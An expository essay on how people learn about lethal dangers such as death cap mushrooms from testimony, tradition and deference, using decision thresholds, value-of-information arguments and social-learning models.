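# Learning about deadly dangers from others: testimony, taboo and the case for deference

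## Dangers that cannot be learned by trying them

People learn about many dangers by experience. A child who touches a hot pan gets a blister and learns to avoid hot pans. People can't learn about other dangers this way, because the first encounter kills them or the harm comes so late that nobody connects it with its cause. They depend instead on what others tell them, what they see others do, and customs whose reasons people may have forgotten. Philosophers have asked when that dependence is reasonable, while anthropologists and psychologists have asked how it works and how often the inherited warnings are true. These questions are hard to answer because a person who obeys a warning usually never finds out whether it was right.

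The death cap, *Amanita phalloides*, is a clear example. This greenish mushroom, native to Europe and now established in California, resembles several edible species. People who have eaten it say it tastes pleasant. The California Department of Public Health warns in *Poisonous Wild Mushrooms* that deadly species can look and taste like safe ones and that cooking, freezing or drying does not make them harmless. The death cap's main poisons, the amatoxins, pass from the gut to the liver and kill liver cells by blocking an enzyme that cells need to make proteins. The lethal dose is about 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or about 7 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person. A single death cap often contains more than that, according to the case report *Diagnosis and Management of Amanita Phalloides Toxicity in the Emergency Department*.

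Someone eating a deadly Amanita mushroom notices nothing wrong during the meal. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026), an account of an outbreak in northern California, reports that vomiting and stomach pain often begin more than six hours later. These early symptoms sometimes go away within a day while the liver damage continues. Even with treatment, 10 to 20 per cent of patients die. Older death rates are higher, especially for children. *Ulcerating Ileocolitis in Severe Amatoxin Poisoning* cites 205 European poisonings between 1971 and 1980, in which 22.4 per cent of all patients and 51.3 per cent of children under ten died.

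Most people who eat a death cap today survive if they reach a hospital. Eating one is still a fair example of a *fatal first error*, a mistake that kills or irreversibly harms the learner, so that the learner cannot use the lesson. The risk of such an outcome is far too great to justify eating the mushroom to find out whether it is poisonous.

### Why personal trial fails

There are four reasons why trying something may teach a person nothing useful, and a fatal first error is only one of them. They are worth distinguishing because one can apply to a danger without the others.

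Delay can also keep a survivor from learning what caused the harm. The patient in the emergency department report, a 59-year-old man, told his doctors about a fish and vegetable curry that had tasted "off" the night before. They diagnosed mushroom poisoning only after interviewing him several times. In the California outbreak, an emergency department sent a 29-year-old man home with a diagnosis of gastroenteritis. He came back the next day and died four days later. If trained clinicians can miss the connection within a day, a person eating alone has little chance of recognizing the cause of a harm that takes months to appear. Untreated maize causes this kind of slow harm. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, describes how ancient Mexicans soaked maize in a solution of ground burnt seashells, which prevents a vitamin deficiency.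 European settlers skipped the soaking, and they could not have discovered their mistake from any one meal because a single plate of untreated maize doesn't make anyone ill.

Sometimes the harm falls on someone other than the person who takes the risk. Women who took thalidomide for morning sickness around 1960 mostly felt better, but many of their babies had stunted or missing limbs. Until the birth, each mother's own experience gave her reason to think well of the drug. Even afterwards, she could not tell from one birth that the pill was the cause, rather than something else that had happened in those nine months. Doctors found the link by comparing many cases.

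Other dangers are too rare for most people to learn about from experience. A great tsunami may strike a given coast once in several generations, so most people who live there will never see one. Those who do need to know beforehand that they should run uphill if the sea draws back from the beach. A survivor may understand what happened but never get to use that knowledge.

### Why a cautious nibble does not help

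Someone might try to limit the danger by starting with a very small amount. *FM 3-05.70*, the US Army's 2002 survival manual, applies this idea in its Universal Edibility Test, for soldiers who must eat unfamiliar plants. They test one part of the plant at a time. During eight hours without food, they hold a piece against the inside of the elbow or wrist, where 15 minutes is usually enough for a reaction. Then they touch a pinch of the prepared plant to the lip for three minutes, lay it on the tongue for 15, and chew it and keep it in the mouth for another 15. If nothing burns, itches or goes numb, they swallow it and wait eight hours. If they are still well, they eat a quarter of a cup and wait another eight hours. If they remain well, the test counts that part of the plant as safe when prepared the same way.

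Testing by graded doses is sensible for many poisons. Oxalates, which occur in many wild plants, can damage the kidneys, but they burn the mouth and throat long before anyone has eaten enough to cause that damage. Let *s* be the smallest dose that produces a noticeable sign and *h* the smallest that does serious harm; let *t* be the delay before the sign appears and *w* the wait before the next, larger dose. Testing works when *s* < *h*, so that some dose produces a sign without serious harm, and *t* < *w*, so that the sign appears before the next dose.

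The death cap fails the timing condition. The Army's *w* is eight hours, but the review *The most dreadful mushroom toxins* puts *t* at anything from 6 to 48 hours. Suppose someone swallows a pinch at noon, feels well at eight in the evening, and then eats the quarter cup. If there is still no pain at four in the morning, the mushroom has passed, yet the first cramps from the quarter cup may not come for another 40 hours. A quarter cup of cooked mushroom may well be most of a cap, and *Medical error in treatment of Amanita phalloides poisoning in pre-hospital care* reports that about 50 grams, or one fruiting body, may kill an adult.

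Among people poisoned by death caps, those with more severe poisoning tend to fall ill sooner, so a small test dose would probably cause symptoms later, if it caused any. Across species, according to *Mushroom Poisoning in the Northeast of Iran*, the mushrooms that sicken people in less than six hours usually cause a mild illness that soon passes, while the late-acting ones are more toxic. Someone who rejected only the mushrooms that caused early symptoms would therefore discard many of the mildly poisonous ones and keep the more toxic ones.

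A more patient tester might succeed, but the process would be slow and could still cause harm. Starting with one gram, doubling each time and waiting three days between doses, the tester would reach 32 grams on the sixth dose, after more than two weeks spent on one kind of mushroom. By the time a warning sign appeared, the tester might already be injured. A 34-year-old man in the California outbreak who ate half a mushroom recovered, but the enzymes that leak from damaged liver cells rose in his blood to roughly two hundred times the usual limit. Toxin levels can also differ between specimens of one species, as the Army manual notes of plants, so passing one specimen would not show that the next was safe.

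The manual forbids soldiers to eat mushrooms in a survival situation because there is "no room for experimentation." Its explanation is partly wrong, at least for the death cap. It describes the most dangerous mushrooms as affecting the central nervous system, but the death cap's amatoxins chiefly attack the liver. The manual is right about the delay before symptoms appear and about the prohibition, and the error does not reduce the protection a soldier gets by obeying.

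### One person's fatal error and a group's

The case for relying on others about deadly dangers rests on the fact that a person who dies from eating a mushroom can't learn from it, but the neighbours may learn a great deal. The California Poison Control System usually hears of fewer than five suspected amatoxin poisonings a year. Between 18 and 29 November 2025 it heard of eleven, and its specialists concluded that something unusual was happening. On 5 December, it and the state health department sent an advisory to health care providers across the state. Posters and broadcasts in several languages followed, so that people could learn of the danger without eating the mushrooms. By the middle of March, Brandecker and colleagues had counted 39 patients, of whom three had needed liver transplants and four had died. One of the four, a man of 67, had eaten a single large mushroom.

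The figures do not show how many people the warning saved. Of the 39 cases, 28 were identified after 29 November, during an exceptional season for the mushrooms, and nobody can count the people who read a poster and decided not to pick a mushroom.

The Army manual gives a similar example from the Army's own history. Early in the Second World War, while preparing to fight in North Africa, the Army believed it could accustom men to less water by gradually cutting their supply during training. This "water discipline" caused hundreds of heat casualties. The manual now tells soldiers to drink at regular intervals and never to ration water. An army can correct a false belief after hundreds of casualties, but a patrol of six with the same belief, alone in the desert without a radio, could all die without anyone else learning that it was false.

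A group therefore learns from a fatal error only if somebody is left alive to connect the harm with its cause and tell others. If a family dies from a shared meal and no one else ever learns what was in the pot, nobody can pass on the lesson or start a custom of avoiding the food. The same would be true of a larger group whose members all made the same mistake at once. A warning against such an error has to rest on something else, such as smaller accidents, harm to animals or reasoning from known causes.

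### Learning from others

*Individual learning* is finding something out by one's own trial and error or reasoning. *Man Eats Wild Mushrooms To See If They're Poisonous, Consumes Death Cap*, from the foraging website Learn Your Land, describes an extreme case in which a man cooked and ate two death caps. He learned that they were poisonous, and after treatment with fluids, charcoal and penicillin and nine days in hospital, he had recovered fully by the fifteenth day. He could hardly have learned this by reasoning alone, because nothing in the look or taste of a death cap implies that it causes liver failure, and people learn the chemistry that would reveal this from others.

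*Social learning* is acquiring a belief or behaviour by watching others, copying them or being told, and it starts early. Slate Star Codex quotes Henrich's account of experiments in which the psychologists Annie Wertz and Karen Wynn offered plants and other objects to infants of eight to eighteen months. Many refused to touch the plants. In a further experiment, infants watched an adult put fruit from a plant, and similar pieces from an artificial object, into his or her mouth. Given a choice afterwards, they chose the plant's fruit more than 75 per cent of the time. They showed no preference if the adult had put the pieces behind an ear instead, so the sight of someone eating seems to have been what mattered. The US Marine Corps' *Survival* manual gives adults similar advice under the heading "Act Like the Natives", telling them to watch what local people eat and when. It also mentions the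 region's animals, which are a riskier guide because, as the Army manual points out, some animals can eat plants that poison humans.

*Testimony* is telling others that something is so, as the health department did when it warned about death caps. A *tradition* is a belief or practice passed across generations, such as the soaking of maize in Mexico. A tradition can be a single sentence. A University of Kentucky guide for foragers repeats the old saying that there are old mushroom hunters and bold mushroom hunters, but no old, bold ones. The joke reflects a real problem with the evidence, since the hunters still alive to recommend boldness are not a fair sample of those who tried it.

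A *taboo* is a culturally transmitted prohibition that people believe brings social or supernatural punishment when broken. The ban on pork in Judaism and Islam is a taboo whether or not it ever protected anyone from disease. *Deference* is letting another person's judgement settle what one believes or does. A forager defers to an expert when she shows him her basket and throws away what he rejects, even though she was sure it was safe to eat. Some philosophers go further and defend *preemption*, the view that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons on a question rather than be added to them.

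Deference can concern belief or action, and a person may defer in one without the other. The health department advises people to avoid wild mushrooms picked by friends or family. Someone may follow this advice and decline her brother's mushrooms even though she thinks that, after twenty years of picking, he is almost certainly right that they are safe. The Slate Star Codex review describes the reverse case, in which a guide in Thailand offered the reviewer a giant cricket. The reviewer believed that it was safe, and even that the guide liked the taste, but still did not eat it. What people avoid is therefore weak evidence of what they believe. An outsider who sees villagers avoid a certain fish cannot tell whether they are convinced that it kills, think there is a small chance that it does, or simply find it disgusting.

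People have long disagreed about how much to take on trust from others. The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, chose the motto *nullius in verba*, roughly "take nobody's word for it", to declare that its fellows would settle questions by experiment rather than authority. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke instead defended "prejudice", by which he meant judgement that people inherit and hold without re-examining it. He thought each person's private stock of reason was small, and advised drawing on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages." The Society's motto suits questions on which an experimenter can be wrong and try again, but Burke's advice is better for dangers like the death cap, a mushroom that can kill a person who tests it by eating it. Burke was defending a monarchy and an established church, however, and it takes a further argument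 to show that long survival is evidence for a constitution in the way that it may be for a method of preparing maize.

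## When a warning should outweigh your own judgement

A person deciding whether to eat an unfamiliar plant could eat one that kills her or go without one that would have fed her. The first mistake is so much worse that she may be right to obey a warning she thinks is probably false. She should ignore the warning only if the danger is unlikely enough, given what she stands to gain and lose by eating the plant.

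### The threshold

Let *B* be everything she gains by eating if the plant is harmless, including later meals once she knows it is safe. Let *L* be what she loses if it is lethal, and *p* the probability that it is. If she goes without, she gains and loses nothing. Eating has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is positive only when

*p* / (1 − *p*) < *B* / *L*.

The left side is the odds that the plant is lethal, so she should eat only if those odds are below the ratio of gain to loss. The threshold probability is *B* / (*B* + *L*). If her loss from dying is 100 times her gain from eating, the threshold is odds of 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1 per cent.

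Medicine has the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that a doctor who can run no more tests should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). Benefit here means how much treatment helps a sick patient, and harm means how much it hurts a healthy one. Refusing a plant is like giving treatment. Its benefit is avoiding *L* and its harm is giving up *B*, so the two formulas are the same.

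Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the loss. If *p* is the probability that a mushroom is a death cap, *L* should be the average loss from eating one, including cases where the patient survives. If *p* is the probability of dying, *L* should be the loss of a life.

### A worked example

In an imaginary valley, 5 per cent of unfamiliar plants are lethal. Local tradition forbids 90 per cent of the lethal plants and 30 per cent of the harmless ones. If *B* is 10 and *L* is 1,000, the threshold is about 1 per cent.

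Of 1,000 unfamiliar plants, 50 are lethal and 950 are harmless. The tradition forbids 45 of the lethal plants and 285 of the harmless ones, so a forbidden plant has a 45 in 330 chance of being lethal, or about 13.6 per cent. The tradition permits 5 lethal plants and 665 harmless ones, so a permitted plant has about a 0.75 per cent chance of being lethal.

A newcomer who obeys every ban gives up 285 good foods to avoid 45 deadly ones. She is still right to obey, because a banned plant has a 13.6 per cent chance of being deadly, almost 14 times the threshold. Simply counting errors is a misleading way to judge the tradition. It is wrong about 290 of the 1,000 plants, while someone who declared every plant harmless would be wrong about only 50, but all 50 of those errors could kill, compared with 5 of the tradition's.

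In this valley, only a permission changes what the newcomer does. Without advice, she faces a 5 per cent chance that any unfamiliar plant is lethal, which is too high, so she should eat none of them. A ban gives her another reason to refuse a plant she would have refused anyway. A permission lowers the probability below the threshold, so she can eat the plant. If she eats every permitted plant, she gains 6,650 from the harmless ones and loses 5,000 from the lethal ones, an average gain of 1.65 across all 1,000 plants. If the tradition forbade every plant, following it would never lead her to a fatal meal, but she would gain nothing from it.

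Bans matter more where lethal plants are rarer. If only 0.5 per cent of unfamiliar plants were lethal, a newcomer with no advice could reasonably eat one. A ban from an equally accurate tradition would raise the probability that the plant is lethal to about 1.5 per cent, and she should then refuse it.

In the original example, the tradition is only just accurate enough for her to trust its permissions. If it caught fewer than about 87 per cent of the lethal plants, or if *L* were above 1,330, she should refuse the permitted plants too. The risks also add up, so someone who tried 100 different permitted kinds would have only about a 47 per cent chance of surviving them all. Most people value their lives at far more than 100 new foods, and they would need a more accurate tradition before trusting its permissions.

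### Adding the eater's own inspection

Now suppose the newcomer knows some botany. By inspection, she judges 80 per cent of the harmless plants safe, but also 20 per cent of the lethal ones. Assume for now that these rates are the same for forbidden and permitted plants. The 1,000 plants then divide as follows.

| Tradition | Her verdict | Lethal | Harmless | Probability lethal | Eat if *B* = 10? | Eat if *B* = 500? |
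|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Dangerous | 36 | 57 | 38.7% | No | No |
| Forbidden | Safe | 9 | 228 | 3.8% | No | Yes |
| Permitted | Dangerous | 4 | 133 | 2.9% | No | Yes |
| Permitted | Safe | 1 | 532 | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |

A forbidden plant that she judges safe still has about a 3.8 per cent chance of being lethal, so she should not eat it. Her judgement reduces the odds that it is lethal by a factor of four, but they would have to fall by a factor of about 16 to reach the threshold for eating it. To overturn the ban, she would have to judge fewer than about 5 per cent of lethal plants safe while still judging 80 per cent of harmless ones safe.

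Her inspection is still useful, because it can overturn a permission. A permitted plant that she calls dangerous has a 2.9 per cent chance of being lethal, so she should leave it alone. If she eats only the permitted plants that she also calls safe, her average gain rises from 1.65 to 4.3 per plant. She therefore has reason to obey the bans while still using her own judgement on the permitted plants, which full preemption would not allow.

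Assuming that she is equally accurate with both kinds of plant may overstate her accuracy. People have little need to ban a plant that looks and smells repulsive. If they mostly ban plants that look good to eat, as the death cap does, she will miss more of the lethal plants among the forbidden ones. If she judged half of those lethal plants safe, a forbidden plant that she called safe would have about a 9 per cent chance of being lethal.

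### How hunger changes the decision

In a famine, the same food is worth more. If *B* rises to 500 while *L* stays at 1,000, the threshold becomes 33 per cent. A forbidden plant still has a 13.6 per cent chance of being lethal, but eating it is now the better choice. The tradition is as accurate as before, but the newcomer should now rely on her own inspection of forbidden plants, eating those she calls safe and refusing those she calls dangerous.

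Hunger can also reduce *L*. Suppose death counts as a loss of 1,000 and she has an even chance of starving if she does not eat. A harmless meal that saves her is worth 500, and a lethal one adds an expected loss of only 500, because she already had an even chance of dying. The threshold is then 50 per cent. More generally, if only death matters, she should eat whenever the plant is less likely to kill her than hunger is.

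Animals also take more risks with food when they are hungry. *Toxin constraint explains diet choice, survival and population dynamics*, a study of a shorebird that eats shellfish, cites models and experiments in which hungrier predators were more likely to accept toxic prey. That prey was only mildly toxic, but in times of hunger people have eaten cassava, a root that can contain dangerous amounts of cyanide, without fully processing it.

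### Why good warnings are often wrong

The physician Randolph Nesse calls the general idea the smoke detector principle. People put up with a detector that goes off when they burn toast because they could die if it missed a fire. In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), he applies this to the body's defences, such as pain, vomiting and anxiety. In his example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should flee whenever the probability of a lion is above 1 per cent.

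Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of the animal's flights will be false alarms, but that figure is right only for noises exactly at the threshold. The animal also flees from noises that are much more likely to be lions, so the overall share of false alarms will be lower. In the valley it is 86 per cent, because the average forbidden plant is well above the threshold. A good warning system can therefore have a high rate of false alarms, but a high rate does not show that the system is good, since a tradition that forbade plants at random would have an even higher rate, 95 per cent.

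Better information can reduce false alarms without making anyone less safe. In the mathematical model in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, how far an animal should lean towards one error depends on the difference in harm between the two errors, while how much effort it should put into telling the cases apart depends on their combined harm. When both errors are very harmful, as in a famine, learning more about the plants is better than leaning heavily towards caution.

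*Error management theory* extends this reasoning to the evolution of human thought. According to the theory, where one kind of error was consistently more harmful to our ancestors, natural selection favoured minds that tend to make the less harmful one. But a person can be cautious without having a biased mind. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, give the example of a bet with a 1 per cent chance of winning 10,000 dollars and a 99 per cent chance of losing one dollar. Someone who takes it knows they will probably lose a dollar, and is still right to take it. In the same way, a woman who sees a long dark object on a forest path can believe it is probably a stick and still walk around it in case it is a snake.

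Efferson and colleagues built a model that separates beliefs from choices and then ran an experiment along the same lines. When one error had worse consequences than the other, people made the less serious error more often. A cue meant to trigger a supposed evolved bias towards seeing signs of other agents everywhere had no detectable effect. This result concerns only one cue for one bias, so it does not rule out others.

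Some evidence suggests that people find warnings more believable than good news. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, worded each of ten facts in two ways, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit. They asked 202 American volunteers how likely the statements were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 7. The hazard versions averaged 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. Fessler and colleagues argue that this tendency is useful because ignoring a true warning usually does more harm than heeding a false one.

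The threshold rule already accounts for that difference in harm. If the newcomer believes a warning more readily because the plant might kill her, and then applies a threshold of 1 per cent for the same reason, she counts the danger twice and will refuse some plants she ought to eat.

The warnings most worth following can be wrong more often than others. Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023), in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, modelled animals that listen to the alarm calls of other species. Listening helps most when the caller is good at spotting predators, the listener is bad at it, and both are vulnerable to the same predators. A caller in similar danger to the listener will tend to give more false alarms to avoid missing a real predator. Its calls can therefore contain more errors in total and still be more useful. Hornbills, for example, respond when monkeys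 call about eagles, which hunt both, but ignore their calls about leopards, which rarely threaten hornbills. A newcomer has similar reason to prefer advice from people who eat food from the same hillside and would die from the same mistakes.

### The value of information when the test can kill

It usually makes sense to find out more before deciding. The mathematician I. J. Good published a well-known proof of this in 1967, although Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that the philosopher Janina Hosiasson had proved the central result in 1931. According to the theorem, getting relevant information for free before choosing never leaves a person worse off in expectation. Whatever she learns, she can still do what she would have done anyway, and sometimes she will learn that something else is better.

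Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that even this principle has exceptions, but they also state two conditions that matter here. The information must be free in every sense, and getting it must not affect anything that the success of the later choice depends on. Tasting a lethal plant kills the taster the first time, so it breaks both conditions.

Suppose the newcomer in the example could send a forbidden plant to a laboratory and get a free and perfect answer. She would have an 86.4 per cent chance of learning that it was harmless and gaining 10, so the test would be worth about 8.6. If she tests the plant by eating it, she has the same expected gain but also a 13.6 per cent chance of losing 1,000. The net value is about −128, the same as if she had eaten the plant with no interest in learning anything.

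A less dangerous test might be a nibble that always reveals whether a plant is lethal but kills some of the people who try it on a lethal plant. For a forbidden plant, the nibble is worthwhile only if it kills fewer than about 6 per cent of those people. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, treat risky medical tests in a similar way. They set two thresholds for the probability of disease, which depend partly on the risk of the test. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

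Tasting a forbidden plant can be worthwhile for a group even when it is a bad bet for the taster. If 16 people would each gain 10 from a new food, their combined expected gain from one person's trial is about 138. That is slightly more than the taster's expected loss of 136, but a self-interested person would still prefer that one of the other 15 tasted it first.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a more general result about artificial learning agents. They consider a learner that is guaranteed to end up acting as well as possible in any computable environment. Such a learner must never permanently stop trying things, because something it has neglected might turn out to be better. They show that, unless the environment offers some way of getting nearly perfect rewards for ever, the learner will eventually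 either be destroyed or be incapacitated, which means losing the ability to bring about its own destruction. The guarantee is also less attractive than it sounds, because it compares the learner with the best it could do from its current position, so a learner stuck in an inescapable trap counts as acting perfectly.

Asking for help can reduce the danger of exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe a learner that leaves exploration to a mentor and is more likely to call on the mentor when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops needing help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of avoiding disaster at each step, as in the calculation for 100 permitted plants. They show that in the worst case, a learner that asks less and less often is almost certain to meet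 disaster, even if the mentor could always avoid it. But if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn, the learner can be nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

This second result assumes that advice about one case carries over to similar cases. The cases must be similar in features that matter to safety, and looking alike isn't enough, since a death cap can look very much like an edible mushroom. Both guarantees are also relative to the mentor, so a learner whose mentor is wrong about which plants are lethal may learn the same mistakes.

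Psychologists and biologists have proposed that people and animals copy others more when learning for themselves is risky or difficult. The psychologist Albert Bandura wrote in 1977 that people rely more on competent examples "the more costly and hazardous the possible mistakes". Kendal, Coolen and Laland review the evidence from animals in *Adaptive Trade-offs in the Use of Social and Personal Information*. In one experiment, guppies learned that one feeder held food and another did not, and then watched other guppies eat at the supposedly empty one. They followed the others if going to the feeder they had learned to use meant losing sight of the shoal, where a lone fish is in more danger from predators, but otherwise trusted their own experience.

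The evidence is mixed. In one experiment, rats kept near cats were less influenced by what another rat had eaten than rats in no danger were. Kendal and colleagues reply that the danger in that experiment came from crossing open ground to reach the food and had little to do with which food the rats chose.

### Warnings with unlimited stakes

The threshold shrinks as *L* grows, so the rule seems to let a warner make up for having no evidence by describing a terrible enough outcome, such as something worse than death.

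In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turns this problem into a story. A mugger without a weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal calculates that this is an excellent deal and hands over the wallet. A threat would work just as well, such as a claim that eating a certain berry will bring 1,000 quadrillion days of torment.

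With ordinary poisons, *L* has a limit. If death is 100 times as bad as the food is good, a warning of death should not stop a person from eating when the probability of death is below 1 per cent, however vividly the warner describes it. A one-in-a-million chance of death would justify refusal only if death were about a million times as bad as the food is good.

A warner who threatens something worse than death can escape that limit, and then any reply to the threat has to rest on *p*. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) imagine a Pascal who lowers the probability as fast as the promised reward grows, so that no promise is big enough to win him over. The mugger then makes a more elaborate offer, and Pascal can resist only by changing his probabilities again, with no good reason except that he wants to keep his wallet. Hiller and Hasan therefore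 suggest that a person can instead discount a tiny chance of an enormous reward if there are many similar chances, which nobody has mentioned, of getting such a reward by choosing differently. The same goes for threats. If there is no more reason to think that spirits punish people for eating the berry than for refusing it, the two possibilities cancel out.

The remaining factor is how much evidence the warning provides. In the valley, a lethal plant is three times as likely as a harmless one to be forbidden by tradition, so a ban triples the odds that a plant is lethal. A warning that people would give about any plant should not change the odds, and neither should one from a neighbour who wants the berries for himself and would call them deadly whether or not they were. Fessler and colleagues list such exploitation among the disadvantages of believing too readily.

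None of this fully solves the problem of tiny probabilities. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas describe an uncomfortable choice between two kinds of theory. A "reckless" theory can prefer almost certain death, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of an enormously long life, to a guaranteed 100 more years. A "timid" theory sometimes rejects a very slightly lower probability of success, however large the prize offered in return. Nobody has to settle this before deciding about a forbidden plant, where the probability is 13.6 per cent and the loss is one life.

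### When warnings conflict

If a second tradition, independent of the first and equally accurate, permits a plant that the first forbids, the probability that the plant is lethal is about 2.2 per cent. The newcomer should still refuse it, because that is above her threshold of 1 per cent.

The more cautious side loses this advantage when both choices could kill. One healer may warn that a patient with a fever will die without a certain bark, while another warns that the bark is poisonous. Neither option is safe, so the patient should choose the one less likely to kill him, and even a small difference in the healers' reliability could decide which that is.

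The number of people giving a warning matters only if they have some independent basis for it. A second ban would raise the probability that a plant is lethal from 13.6 to about 32 per cent if the second group had reached it independently, but would leave it unchanged if they had copied it from the first. *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, a study of how groups decide when one error is worse than another, concludes that members of large groups should avoid a strong initial lean towards the safer response, because otherwise they will often set off a false cascade, in which people react to each other's alarm with little evidence of danger. A newcomer who hears the same warning from ten neighbours should therefore ask where each of them heard it.

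### Avoidance can kill too

People can die if they refuse food, water or medicine because of a false warning. Likewise, an animal that fled from every noise would starve. In the model by Turner and colleagues, an animal that encounters predators very often can do better by ignoring other species' alarms and continuing to feed.

These deaths belong in *B*, which covers everything a person gives up by obeying. Considering each ban separately can underestimate *B*. A family that obeys a single ban can eat something else, but the tradition in the example forbids 285 harmless plants out of 950, and false alarms may accumulate over generations. Each food the family gives up makes the remaining ones more valuable. Each ban may therefore be worth obeying if it were the only one, even though obeying all of them would leave the family dangerously short of food.

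When that happens, the family should not give up all the bans at once. With *L* at 1,000, eating a forbidden plant becomes worthwhile once *B* reaches about 40 if the plant has passed the newcomer's inspection, about 158 if she has not inspected it, and about 632 if she has inspected it and called it dangerous.

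## How a group comes to know what kills its members

The tradition in the imaginary valley forbids 90 per cent of the lethal plants, but nobody who died from eating one could have told the others what it was. The living can find out in three ways. Witnesses may work out what killed someone. People with a safer habit may outlive those without it, so that the young mostly see the safer habit and copy it. Someone may also infer the danger from a sick animal, a narrow escape or a milder case.

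### Witnesses, survivors and near misses

Witnesses can learn from a single death, but they may not know which of the dead person's actions to blame. Suppose a man in the valley dies after eating five unfamiliar plants in one day, and his neighbours are sure that exactly one of the plants killed him. Without further clues, each plant has a 20 per cent chance of being the lethal one. That is far above the newcomer's threshold of 1 per cent, so the neighbours should avoid all five, though four of the bans will be false alarms. They can shorten the list if they remember other people who ate any of the plants and stayed well.

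Copying survivors doesn't require anyone to work out the cause of death. Deffner and McElreath (2020), in *When Does Selection Favor Learning from the Old?*, call the process that makes this work demographic filtering. In one of their examples, half of those who learn for themselves find the right behaviour when young. They then have a 93 per cent chance of surviving each period, compared with 85 per cent for the others. If the right behaviour stays the same, 71 per cent of those still alive after ten periods have it, and 86 per cent after twenty. A child who copies a random old person is then more likely to get it right than one who experiments.

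Old people are worse models when the right behaviour changes often. Let *u* be the chance that it changes in any period, and let σ be the survival rate without the right behaviour divided by the rate with it. Deffner and McElreath show that, in a population of roughly constant size, older people are more likely to behave correctly only if the share of young people who learn the right behaviour is below 1 − *u*/(1 − σ). With the survival rates above and a 1 per cent chance of change, that limit is 88 per cent. If the chance is 9 per cent, the limit is below zero, so older people are never more likely to behave correctly.

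A group can infer a danger from animals or near misses without anyone dying, but these inferences are less reliable. A hunter who falls through thin ice and climbs out can tell others what the ice looked like. A herder whose goat dies after eating a shrub has some reason to avoid the shrub, although a plant that kills goats may be harmless to people. Such weak evidence can still justify a ban, because little evidence is needed to warrant avoiding something that may kill.

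### A simulation in which choices kill

Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016), in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, simulated a population of 100 agents. At every step, each agent chooses one of ten options, which might stand for foods or places to look for food. Each option has a reward between 0 and 20. Up to seven of the ten are dangerous, and an agent that picks a dangerous one has a 50 per cent chance of dying.

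Agents keep an estimate of what each option is worth. Without inherited knowledge, they start every estimate at 10. They strongly favour options with high estimates, and after each choice they survive, they move that option's estimate 30 per cent of the way towards the reward they received. The survivors then produce offspring to replace the dead, and those that have collected more reward are more likely to reproduce.

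Every agent learns from its own choices, and its genes determine whether it can also learn by watching others and whether it passes its estimates on to its offspring at birth. At each step, an agent that can watch observes one randomly chosen agent and learns from the result as if the result were its own, except that it counts a death as a reward of −1,000. The simulation starts with agents that have neither ability and runs for 50,000 steps, so that natural selection can spread whichever abilities help.

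An agent that learns only from its own choices can never find out that an option is deadly. It learns the size of the reward if it survives and nothing if it dies. Parents with no other source of information therefore pass on which options rewarded them but not which ones kill. They may even recommend a deadly option. Suppose a parent tries a dangerous option once, survives and receives a reward of 18. Its estimate of the option's reward rises from 10 to 12.4, and its offspring inherit that estimate. Under the agents' choice rule, the offspring are then about 11 times as likely to pick this option as one the parent never tried.

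An agent can learn that an option is deadly by watching another agent die from it. If the observer had valued that option at 10, it lowers its estimate to −293 and will practically never choose it. If it can also pass on its estimates, its offspring avoid the danger from birth.

In dangerous environments where the rewards changed over time, agents with both inheritance and the ability to watch others came to dominate. Agents that could only watch usually did badly when rewards were fixed or changed slowly, because newborns had to make their first choices before they had seen anyone else's. Agents with only inheritance did fairly well when rewards never changed. They could avoid dangers they knew nothing about by sticking to whatever had kept their parents alive, but they got into trouble when the old choices stopped bringing rewards and they had to try something else.

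Lindström and colleagues also ran a version in which the dangerous option had a one in 1,000 chance of changing at each step. Agents with both abilities did best by a wide margin. This version had only one dangerous option because whole populations died out when there were more.

In other runs, agents could inherit leanings towards or away from particular options. These leanings greatly reduced deaths, but they also reduced rewards, because agents kept to a few familiar options when better ones were available. Deaths can thus shape a population's behaviour through genes as well as learning. But genes are of little help against a new danger, and the inherited leanings contributed little when the dangerous option could change.

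The simulation favours social learning. Agents copy without error or penalty, which Lindström and colleagues call a "best case scenario". Watchers also see at once which choice was fatal. But a villager whose neighbour falls ill from a death cap has to consider everything he ate over the past two days, and she may blame the wrong dish. If so, she will pass a false warning on to her children, who may go on eating the mushroom.

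### Why copying alone does not help a group

Copying spreads knowledge, but someone has to acquire it first. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, modelled the consequences using an imaginary species, the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves which of two behaviours suits the current environment. They always get it right, but finding out reduces their fitness. The others copy a random member of the previous generation.

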